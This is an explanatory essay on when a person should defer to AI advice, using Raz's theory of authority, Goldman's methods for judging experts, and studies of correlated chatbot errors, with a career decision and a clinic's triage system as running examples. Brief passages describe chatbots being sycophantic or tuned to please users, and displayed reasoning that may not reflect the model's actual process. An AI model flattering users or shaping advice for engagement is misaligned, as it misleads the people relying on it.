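# Knowing When an AI System Is the Better Judge of Your Reasons

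## What it means for an AI to be the better judge of your reasons

An AI system is the better judge of a person's reasons when that person would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, to follow the system's advice than to decide without it. The idea comes from Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal and political philosopher who taught at Oxford and Columbia. Raz proposed the service conception of authority to explain how anyone could have good grounds for letting another person's decision replace their own. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. Raz wrote about governments and laws, but people now face the same problem of when to follow an answer as they take to AI systems the questions they used to take to doctors, lawyers and friends.

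Many of these systems are large language models, the kind that today's chatbots run on. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, and the models answer in ordinary language. Other AI systems do one narrow job, such as reading X-rays.

In one hypothetical case, Mara is deciding whether to leave her job. She has described her situation at length to a chatbot, which has recommended that she leave. She will decide once, about her own life, and will never see how the other choice would have gone. In a second hypothetical case, a clinic's managers are deciding whether staff should follow an AI system's recommendations for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The clinic sorts patients every day and soon learns how some of them fared.

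### Reasons that apply to you anyway

For Raz, a reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something, and it can apply to someone regardless of what they believe. If Mara's employer is about to run out of money, she has a reason to look for another job even if nobody has told her. Her savings, her family's needs and the kind of work she finds worth doing also give her reasons. All of these reasons apply to her before she gets any advice.

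Raz set out his central condition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in a passage quoted in McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011). The normal way to show that a legislator, for example, has authority over a driver is to show that the driver would probably act better on the reasons she already has by accepting the legislator's directives and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This is the normal justification condition, which Raz called a thesis. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who cares nothing about water toys still wants the club to run well, and the board is better placed than she is to weigh the risks. She therefore serves her own interest by following the rule, even though it comes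 with no explanation.

Raz also held that a directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive it. A chatbot tuned by its developer to keep Mara subscribed would not meet this requirement if the tuning shaped its advice. His independence condition limits authority to matters on which it is better to act well on one's reasons than to decide for oneself, which may exclude some of life's biggest choices.

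Raz had commands in mind, whereas a chatbot gives advice. McBride reconstructs an exchange in which the philosopher Stephen Darwall put to Raz a case close to Mara's. If Darwall would provide better for his retirement by doing whatever a financial expert told him, surely she would still not gain a right to his obedience. Raz agreed. The expert has epistemic authority, so Darwall should believe what she tells him about pension funds because of her expertise, but she has no practical authority, meaning the standing to put him under a duty. An AI adviser is in the expert's position at best, so Mara would wrong nobody by ignoring it. Raz's comparison between following and not following still applies to advice. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, notes that Raz justifies deference to experts on the same basis as deference to the law.

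Quigley gives two ways a law can satisfy Raz's condition. The people who drafted it may have expertise that citizens lack, and a common rule lets everyone act on the assumption that others will follow it. A triage system could bring both benefits to the clinic. If the day and night staff sort patients by the same list, no patient loses her place when the shift changes, which is useful even if the list is no more accurate than a good nurse. But as Quigley says, coordination isn't enough, since a tyranny can coordinate people too. The managers still have to find out whether the list sorts patients well.

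Some philosophers would object that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, which would rule out AI systems if they have no beliefs. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, replies that some AI systems already seem to function as epistemic authorities, so the accounts that require beliefs must be wrong. That inference is rather hasty. Still, the normal justification condition concerns how well the person who follows the advice would do, and Mara can do better or worse by following a chatbot's advice whatever one thinks about its mind.

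### Better than what, and at what

Whether the condition holds depends as much on the person as on the AI. Raz compares deferring to an authority with trying to follow one's reasons directly, and people who decide for themselves rarely decide alone. The AI therefore has to do better than whatever the person would otherwise have done. Without the chatbot, Mara would talk to her sister and to a former colleague who made the same move. Someone with a rash would see a doctor, or put it off for a month.

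A source's reliability is the share of cases it judges correctly, for a stated kind of case under stated conditions. Suppose an AI system sorts 85 patients in 100 correctly (the figures are invented). Following it seems worse than relying on the staff at a clinic whose experienced nurses get 92 right, but clearly better at a clinic where an untrained receptionist sorts the night patients and gets 70 right. The number of correct answers is only a proxy for how well people act on their reasons. If the nurses' eight errors include a missed stroke, and the system's fifteen errors are all patients whom a doctor saw sooner than necessary, the first clinic may still have reason to switch.

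A reliability figure also applies to a domain, the set of questions and circumstances for which someone claims it holds. Raz likewise thought that a person may have reason to defer to an authority on some questions and not others. In his example, retold by Quigley, a pharmacologist has little reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe for her to take, but as much reason as anyone else to defer to it outside pharmacology. Lange uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority, which ties it to a particular person, domain, time and goal. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to chatbots, gives the examples of a calculator, which many people trust over their own arithmetic, and an AI tool that may have authority to draft a summary that someone must then check against the originals.

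Evidence that a source is reliable can come from its track record, which is how its past answers or recommendations compare with what turned out to be right. It can also come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers that researchers use to score AI systems. A system's stated confidence can help too if it is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Each kind of evidence applies only to the kind of task it was drawn from. If a system scores well on medical exam questions, the clinic's managers would still have to find out separately whether it does well with a frightened man at the front desk who describes his chest pain in half-sentences.

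Quigley doubts that anyone can draw the boundaries of a domain in advance. He imagines a government that has sensibly restricted travel between districts during a pandemic. One citizen has a sick relative a few streets away, across a district line, who is suffering without proper care. The citizen has no special knowledge of pandemics, but she knows about her relative, and Quigley calls this accidental expertise. Anyone might have it on any subject, so nobody can list beforehand the cases in which the authority's judgement is better. Mara is no expert on careers, but she has plenty of accidental expertise, such as knowing that her difficult manager retires in March. A chatbot can take that into account if she types it in, whereas a statute written for millions cannot, so the problem is milder for AI advice than for law. It remains a problem because she may not realise which of the things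 she knows matter.

### Whether the person has to know

Even if an AI is the better judge of your reasons, it matters whether anybody can tell, according to an argument in Raz's *The Problem of Authority* (2006) that Kirby quotes at length. The point of having an authority is to act better on one's reasons, and people can do that reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority. Someone who follows the right guide without trustworthy grounds for believing it is the right one has been lucky, and Raz calls such a belief "haphazard". He concluded that "to exist authorities must be knowable", a requirement known as the knowability condition.

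Raz held that the inquiry should suit the importance of the matter. On Kirby's interpretation, people need only be able to carry it out, even if they haven't done so. Mara can ask a chatbot which of two bus routes is quicker without any inquiry. Asking it whether to leave her job calls for more, and the clinic should inquire more thoroughly still, because a wrong answer there could kill someone.

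Kirby then asks whether the person must believe that the authority satisfies Raz's conditions. He finds passages in Raz that support each answer.

On what one could call the belief reading, a person must believe that following an authority will help her follow her reasons better. People then use their own judgement to adopt an authority, much as they would a technical instrument, so Raz can keep his claim that following an authority leaves a person's self-reliance intact. Kirby concedes that people can do what they have reason to do without this belief, for instance because they fear punishment or because somebody has manipulated them. The belief becomes necessary if the aim is for people to act with the intention of following their reasons better.

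On the fact reading, it is enough that she would do better, whatever she believes. According to Kirby, Raz needs this reading for his political philosophy. Raz held that a government acting on a true view of the good has authority even over citizens who reject that view and always will.

The obvious compromise is to require only that people could come to know if they inquired. Kirby replies that sustained inquiry has entrenched disagreement on questions such as abortion, so many people could not. He also doesn't think it helps to limit the test to people of normal capacities. If "normal" means average, the majority's errors could defeat authority, and if it means capable of seeing the truth, the test is empty. He then considers a solution on which a government has authority only over those who accept it and a separate right to coerce the rest. On this view, oddly, the state could restrain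 a lawbreaker who rejects its authority but could not punish him for breaking a law that never bound him.

If the fact reading is right, an employer that was sure of its AI system could tell Mara that she ought to follow it even if she couldn't see why, whereas on the belief reading the employer would have to convince her first. The belief reading is more natural for private advice, because Mara has to choose whom to listen to and can only choose on the evidence she has.

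The clinic is a harder case because its patients didn't choose the triage system and may not even have heard of it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defends a publicity requirement that fits their situation: when some people use computational systems to exercise power over others, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that they do so legitimately. This is close to the compromise Kirby rejects, but his objection is weaker here. Unlike people who disagree about abortion, people who disagree about whether a triage system misses more strokes than the nurses do can go through the same records and end up agreeing.

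### Acting as if, and acting better

Placani doubts that people can satisfy the knowability condition even after a diligent inquiry. Her main objection relies on a distinction, which Raz accepted, between believing a claim and accepting it. Someone accepts a claim when she acts on the assumption that it is true because she thinks she has enough reason to do so. A person can do either without the other. In an example Placani takes from Michael Bratman, a person believes that a very tall ladder is stable but checks it before acting on that belief because so much is at stake. Scientists, on the other hand, often work with a theory they do not think is true. Placani argues that Raz's condition supports only acceptance. If Mara would do better by treating the chatbot as an authority, she has reason to act as if it were one, but it does not follow that it is one or that she should believe it is.

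That gap is serious for a theory of who may rule, but it matters much less to someone taking advice. Mara needs to believe only that she would do better by following the chatbot, not that it is legitimate in any grand sense. Whether she would do better is a factual question, and her evidence on it can be good or bad.

Placani's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Raz writes of conforming to "right reason" without fully explaining what it is or how to find it. To check whether an authority helps them act better, people need some idea of what acting better means, and that idea varies with their values and traditions. The clinic has a workable standard, which is whether patients who needed urgent care got it, although someone must still decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each emergency caught. Mara's case is harder, because if she leaves and ends up poorer, freer and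 a little lonely, two honest friends could disagree about whether she acted better on her reasons.

The independence condition is a further problem for Mara because she may find no common scale for weighing a good choice against a choice of her own. Raz conceded that in such cases it can be "undetermined" whether a person is subject to authority at all. Placani points out that Mara could not then know whether the condition holds.

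In Raz's theory, a legitimate directive preempts a person's own reasons, meaning it replaces them instead of adding to them. Placani observes that people who are no longer allowed to act on their own reasons, or perhaps even consult them, may be unable to tell whether the authority is getting things right. If a clinic's nurses stop forming their own view of each patient, the clinic could within months have nothing to compare the AI with. Quigley reads Raz as allowing people to think about the reasons they have set aside, so long as they do not act on them. On that reading, the nurses could write down their own judgement before following the system's, and the managers could compare the two later.

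### Three questions to keep apart

Three questions can have different answers: whether the AI is the better judge of a person's reasons, whether anyone can know that it is, and whether that person knows it now.

The AI may be the better judge even though nobody has checked. Perhaps the chatbot's advice to Mara is excellent, and much wiser than her sister's.

Whether anyone can know this depends on what evidence is available. The clinic can have its nurses and the AI sort the same patients, then check which patients turned out to be seriously ill. But Mara will live only one of two possible lives, and no researcher can observe the other. Researchers could at most tell her how people who took such advice generally fared, and she would still have to judge how closely she resembles them.

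Even when the evidence exists, the person who needs it may not be able to use it. The company that sells the triage system might have a careful study that the managers have never seen. Or the managers might have read the study but lack the training to judge it. This is a case of the novice–expert problem, which is how someone without expertise can justifiably tell who has it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed several sources of evidence that a novice can use. It's also possible that the study was sound but the company has since replaced the model that was tested.

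Feeling sure that an AI judges your reasons better than you do doesn't show that it does. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* traces deference to chatbots partly to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things, which other psychological effects then build into an impression of superior thinking. The paper focuses on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that some models display with their answers. After a long, patient conversation with such a chatbot, Mara may be certain that it understands her situation better than she does. She could be right. But if the manner of the answer persuaded her, bad advice given in the same manner would have persuaded her just as well.

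## How a non-expert can identify an expert, and whether the methods carry over to AI

Mara needs a way to judge the chatbot by something other than how well it talks. People faced the same problem with human experts long before chatbots existed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that it need not be.

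Goldman imagines a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on, and no time to train. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can also work out true answers to new questions about it. He lists five sources of evidence the novice could use to choose between the two: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise by "meta-experts", signs of interest or bias, and track records.

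### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can find out for herself whether it is true, and esoteric if only an expert can. An expert's argument usually contains both kinds, but most of its premises are esoteric, so the novice can rarely follow it to its conclusion. She can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, and so is more likely to be right. Goldman has only limited trust in this inference, because a well-coached witness can also reply quickly and smoothly.

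Being able to answer objections is much weaker evidence of expertise in a chatbot than in a person. A person who can answer any objection about pension law has usually spent years on the subject, but a language model writes fluently even about subjects it gets wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,042 questions, 737 of which called for a written answer. Models whose written answers addressed the question more directly tended to give less correct answers (the rank correlation was −0.46), so directness would have been a poor guide for a layperson choosing among them.

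The same experiment suggests a more useful method for novices, which is to check whether the legal norms a model cites exist. Only about half of the norms that the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong norm or nonexistent. Anyone with access to the statute book can look up a cited article. If the article is real, the argument may still be bad, but if it is invented, the novice has learned something important without any legal training. Experiments would have to establish how often people catch errors this way.

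### Agreement

Mara could also ask a second chatbot. If it too recommends leaving, she will probably feel more confident, but whether she should depends on how independent its answer is of the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if a hundred followers agree with the guru, and each is exactly as reliable as he is, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

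Goldman makes the point with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim that Mara should leave, and let X and Y stand for the first and second chatbot's endorsing it. Then:

odds of H after both answers = odds of H before × P(X if H) / P(X if not H) × P(Y if X and H) / P(Y if X and not H)

The last fraction is what the second chatbot adds. It is greater than 1 only if the second chatbot is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

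Suppose the odds start out even and each chatbot is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. The first recommendation takes the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second chatbot's errors are independent of the first's, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second chatbot copies the first, its agreement multiplies the odds by 1, and Mara stays at 80%. Even a second chatbot that follows the first only 40% of the time adds nothing if it is as likely to follow a false claim as a true one.

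Companies train their language models separately but on much of the same text, so the models' answers are probably neither fully independent nor simply copies of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. One of its datasets held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for anyone seeking a second opinion, because people naturally take their questions to the best models they can find.

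Newer models have the same problem. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was already known. Each model was right in 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to convert a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

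equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If two chatbots are each right 80% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, they are right about 85% of the time when they agree on a two-way choice. Mara's second opinion therefore helps, but only about a third as much as an independent one would.

Larger panels help less than one might hope. On the multiple-choice part of the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a person would have needed to know which one to believe, which is the novice–expert problem again. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026),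 all nine models on a panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand.

Choosing models from different families is an obvious precaution, but the evidence for it is mixed. It helped a little in *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers 17 models that handle both images and text and reports a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families. Hossain and colleagues also found that top models from different companies shared about as many errors as top models from the same company. They got more independence by adding weaker models to strong ones, but the resulting panel was slightly less accurate than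 the three strong models alone.

Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Liu had one model make 12 attempts at each of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, then compared ways of choosing among them. The model's most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems, and the answer favoured by a panel of separately trained models was right on 56.7%. The panel unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for none of these problems, 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14% of a broad multiple-choice test. This is partly because a competition problem can have hundreds of possible answers, so models that get it wrong tend to give different wrong answers. Mara's question has only two possible answers, so any two chatbots that get it wrong will agree.

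Asking the same chatbot again is even worse. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

### Appraisals and interests

Goldman treats a person's credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with its holder. AI systems have something similar. Stanford's HELM project publishes models' scores on standard questions, university teams such as Manrique's test models in their own fields, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration review AI tools that count as medical devices. The clinic's managers can look for a regulator's approval without knowing any medicine. They would learn that the tool is acceptable for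 a stated use, but not whether it sorts patients better than their nurses do. Mara has fewer credentials to check, because no regulator licenses chatbots to give career advice.

A test score also depends on who marks the answers. Testers often use one language model to mark another's, and Kim and colleagues found that every model they tried as a marker scored models less accurate than itself too highly. When both models made the same mistake, the marker counted it as correct. The overscoring was often greater when both came from the same company. Someone who reads that a system scored 90% should therefore ask whether the answers were marked against an answer key or by another model.

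On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Researchers funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of their reports, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason for the clinic to give less weight to a study that the system's vendor funded.

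Lange suggests that AI systems could have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they operate without social or economic pressures. That's partly true, because a chatbot earns no commission if Mara takes a particular job, but the developer that decides how to train it is under economic pressure. The developer probably doesn't care whether Mara leaves her job, but it wants her to enjoy the conversation and come back, which could favour encouraging advice over unwelcome advice. Goldman warns that a bias running through a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, since the other experts she consults will share it. Companies that compete for the same users have similar reasons to please them, so asking a rival's chatbot may not help.

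### Track records

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. At first it is hard to see how she could use it, because she would need to know the right answers to count how often the expert has been right, and a novice by definition doesn't know them.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. One example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Today only someone with astronomical training can judge it, but on the day itself anybody in Santa Fe can look up and see. A novice who learns that somebody made this claim correctly years in advance, along with many others like it, can infer that this person has special knowledge without learning any astronomy herself. Similarly, people who have no idea what is wrong with an air conditioner can tell whether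 it works after an engineer has tried to repair it.

A correct answer is less likely to be luck when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks the right drug out of tens of thousands almost certainly did not guess. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so it takes many more correct answers to show that someone isn't guessing.

Much of the clinic's work becomes exoteric within days, meaning that non-experts can check it. On Monday evening the managers can't tell whether the man at the front desk is having a heart attack, but by Wednesday a hospital has run tests and they can read the diagnosis in his discharge letter. If someone wrote down the system's recommendation on Monday, the managers can then check it against the diagnosis.

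Mara's question may never become exoteric in this way, because she can't look up later whether leaving was right. If the chatbot tells her that her employer will run short of money by spring, she can wait and see whether it does. But a correct forecast is evidence that the chatbot understands company finances, which is only part of what she is asking about.

### When you are one of the candidates

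Goldman's novice chooses between two strangers, but in Raz's comparison Mara is one of the two candidates, so she has to estimate her own reliability as well as the chatbot's.

When Mara and the chatbot disagree, whether she should follow its advice depends partly on how reliable her own judgment is. Suppose the chatbot recommends leaving while Mara thinks she should stay, and suppose again that it is right 80% of the time and that its errors are independent of hers. If Mara is right about such things 60% of the time, the probability that she should leave is about 73%. If she is right 90% of the time, the probability is about 31%, even though the chatbot and its advice are the same.

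She is badly placed to find that out. She has made few decisions of this kind, and she has an interest in the answer, since staying would spare her a job search she dreads. She may also be tempted to test the chatbot against her own opinions. Goldman points out that scientists assess one another this way, but they can do so because they are already experts. If Mara marks the chatbot wrong whenever it disagrees with her, she can never find that it is the better judge. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with their AI markers, which underrated models more accurate than themselves because they could not recognise right answers to questions they had got wrong.

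The chatbot's errors are also not independent of Mara's. Nearly all its information about her situation comes from her, so if she leaves out her own part in a quarrel with her manager, its advice won't account for it. And to the extent that the chatbot is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answers they want, its agreement partly reflects her own view.

The clinic's managers are in a much better position, because the people they would compare with the system are the nurses and not themselves.

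### Whether the methods only extend trust

Goldman's methods may not work even for identifying human experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these methods but argues that they do so only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust a professor because of her post, just as someone who trusts an institute of climate sceptics will trust its prizewinners. Both have checked credentials, but neither has found out whether the institution deserved trust, because that would take expertise.

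Levy makes a similar point about each of Goldman's sources. For instance, to judge whether scientists agree for good reasons, a person has to know how much those scientists ought to rely on one another, which varies by field. When an expert in one field passes judgement on questions in another, philosophers call it epistemic trespassing. Levy thinks a novice who decides between experts does much the same and is at least as unreliable.

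Levy uses a car mechanic to show why track records are hard to assess. If the new brake pads work, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit brake pads, but the customer still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out, she would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. Track records are even harder to assess in public disputes. Researchers disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to assess, people have generally done so already and the dispute is over.

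Levy's argument seems to apply only partly to AI. Levy is right that the clinic cannot do without trust, since managers who check the system against discharge letters are trusting the hospital's laboratory and the doctors who wrote the letters. But the nurses and the vendor both accept those letters, so relying on them doesn't settle the comparison in advance. A manager who began by trusting the nurses could discover that they missed more strokes than the system did. Levy denies that Goldman's methods can correct a novice in this way, but it seems that a track record can, provided the outcomes are clear and both sides accept them.

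His claim that people have already read the useful records fits long-running public disputes better than new technology. Quite possibly nobody has tested this triage system on patients like the clinic's, and the managers can start keeping a record themselves. Agreement between models is also easier to assess than agreement between scientists. Kim and colleagues could count the errors that language models shared on questions with known answers, so they didn't need a theory of how much the models ought to depend on one another.

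The problem of the brake pads is harder to solve. If the system sends a patient straight to a doctor and she recovers, she might have recovered just as well in the waiting room. We can learn from her discharge letter that she had a serious illness, but not what would have happened if she had waited.

Levy is mostly right about Mara. She will probably choose a chatbot because a friend recommended it or because she has heard of the company, and both are ways of extending trust. The danger for her is bad advice that sounds sensible, because a chatbot giving it looks just like one that is working. Levy remarks in passing that he can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working, since it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down, but this is true only of breakdowns. He would rather improve people's surroundings than their judgement. When buyers no longer knew their sellers personally,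 regulation and trade associations helped make honest dealers recognisable, and he wants similar arrangements for sources of information.

### Whether an AI can be an expert at all

Some philosophers would say that it is a mistake to look for expertise in an AI system. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions are. They allow that a person who uses an AI system successfully can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. According to a summary of their view in IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from a bioethics institute in Zurich, an AI system on its own can have only a weak authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that if language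 models cannot take responsibility or answer for what they say, they cannot be epistemic authorities.

Mizrahi is replying to the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who is more willing than Mizrahi to count AI systems as artificial epistemic authorities. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, places Hauswald among those who revise old concepts or invent new ones to suit AI. The thesis recommends reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, without claiming that it is one. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also defend the comparison with human experts. They say it was meant to prove only that an AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

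We may be able to apply Raz's comparison without settling any of this, just as we could without settling whether an AI has beliefs. A sailor who goes by a barometer may act better on her reasons than one who goes by the look of the sky, even though the barometer understands nothing and cannot take responsibility for a forecast.

The dispute does affect how much the evidence is worth. Goldman's expert can answer new questions as well as old ones, and people can do this largely because they understand the subject. If a triage system sorts patients well without understanding illness, the clinic has less reason to expect it to handle a disease that is new to it. Responsibility matters because someone will have to explain to a patient's family why she waited four hours. The system can't do that, so the managers need reasons for relying on it that they would be willing to give the family.

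## Whether reliability is enough when no one can follow the reasoning

The clinic's managers could justify having relied on the triage system to a patient's family by explaining how it reached its recommendation, or by showing that its recommendations are usually right. With the most powerful AI systems, they can only show that the recommendations are usually right, because nobody can follow the computation from beginning to end. Philosophers disagree about whether reliability alone is enough.

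### Why nobody can follow it

According to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that matters to whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque if, given human limits, she could never know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, describe two ways a person can fail to know every step. A computer may produce and discard its steps too fast for anyone to see them, or a person may be able to see every step but never have time to check them all. Opacity depends on the person as well as the machine. For example, someone who understands a processor's circuits and writes a tiny program that prints "hello world" could justify every step.

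No one could follow the reasoning of a large language model. It performs billions of calculations to produce each word, using numbers that come from training and that no engineer chose individually. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that many such systems are black boxes even to their developers. Some chatbots display reasoning along with their answers, but the same opaque process produces that text, which may not describe the process accurately.

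Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, notes that people can fully explain simpler AI systems, such as a decision tree or a basic statistical formula, and that these often predict as well as complex models when the data are well organised. The managers should therefore ask whether a points score based on age, pulse and blood pressure would sort patients just as well as a language model. But such a score couldn't use a man's own description of his chest pain, which is a reason to want a language model.

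### Justified by a reliable process

In 1979 Goldman, whose methods for identifying experts Mara tried to use, also proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a good machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but not if a bad machine made today's good cup by luck.

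Durán and Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On their view, if a person believes something about a simulation's results because a reliable simulation produced them, her belief is justified even if she doesn't follow the steps.

In Goldman's version, nobody has to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher who cites a test as evidence that a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting the test. This creates a chain in which the clinic trusts the system because its recommendations match the hospital's diagnoses, trusts the diagnoses because of the blood tests, and trusts the blood tests because the laboratory calibrates its equipment. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where such a chain ends. In practice, the clinic can probably stop at a link that nobody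 involved doubts.

### Four sources of evidence

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They had in mind simulations of things like epidemics, so not all four suit a triage system equally well.

The first is verification and validation. Verifying a program means checking that it correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and validating it means comparing its results with the world. The clinic's supplier could verify that the software opens the right patient's record and doesn't confuse Fahrenheit with Celsius. Verification can't go much further, because a trained language model isn't built on an explicit theory of illness whose equations someone could check, so most of the evidence must come from validation. The managers would compare the system's recommendations for several hundred patients with the hospital's diagnoses, then decide whether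 the system is accurate enough for the patients they expect to see.

Robustness analysis means comparing models built in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't come from a quirk in one of them. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other represented whole populations and the travel between them. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although one's estimate of the share of people affected was 5–10% higher. The clinic could run its patients' details through a second triage system, but this is probably its weakest source of evidence, because language models often make the same mistakes. A points score designed by emergency doctors would be a better comparison than a second language model. Staff could also reword a patient's complaint to see whether the recommendation changes,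 which would test whether the system is consistent but not whether it is right.

The third source is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. The managers would want to know how well similar systems had worked at other clinics, including any that stopped using them. Success in one place may not carry over to another. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although reporters found that IBM had exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best.

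The last source is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge whether its results are plausible. At the clinic, emergency nurses could review which symptoms the system asks about and check its recommendations for dangerous ones. Such review matters in cases like one Durán discusses, in which a model that predicted the risks of pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but these patients had probably done well only because hospitals gave them extra care, so doctors would not have accepted it as a guide to treatment. A triage system with the same flaw could match past records very well and still send breathless patients with asthma to the waiting room.

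Durán and Formanek don't give the four sources numerical weights, but they consider validation strong and expert opinion weak on its own, since an expert's views may be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce and expert judgement has to count for more. Data are also scarce for Mara's question, since few people could say how her chatbot's career advice has turned out. The best evidence she could get might be the opinion of experienced career counsellors who had read a sample of that advice.

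### Whether to demand transparency anyway

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. He now sorts the evidence into three groups: technical performance, such as accuracy and the handling of errors; how well the algorithm draws on established scientific knowledge; and the social process of debate and further testing through which other people come to accept or reject its results. He also defines reliability as a propensity, meaning that a reliable algorithm would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases. A good record is therefore evidence of reliability, but not the same thing.

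Durán's opponents think that justifying an output requires showing how the algorithm's inner workings led to it. He replies with the example of a notorious neural network, which the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that if we could see exactly how it weighed the curve of a mouth or the distance between the eyes, we would understand the classification but still have no reason to believe that the person was a criminal. He says computational reliabilism correctly implies that the output is unjustified, because the program had no connection with anything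 researchers know about crime.

Transparency can still be useful even though, as the example shows, it isn't sufficient. Anyone who learned that the program went by the curve of the mouth would have good reason to distrust it. Durán mentions a program that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Someone who knows this can predict, without testing the program, that it will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. It seems better to treat transparency, when we can get it, as one more source of evidence about reliability.

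The face program is also awkward for reliabilism, since by the usual measures it was highly reliable. Durán answers that accuracy alone doesn't establish reliability, and in a footnote he doubts that the program would do as well on a larger and more diverse set of photographs. The footnote seems to be the better answer, because the figure of 0.954 came from one collection of photographs and Wu and Zhang treated it as true of faces in general.

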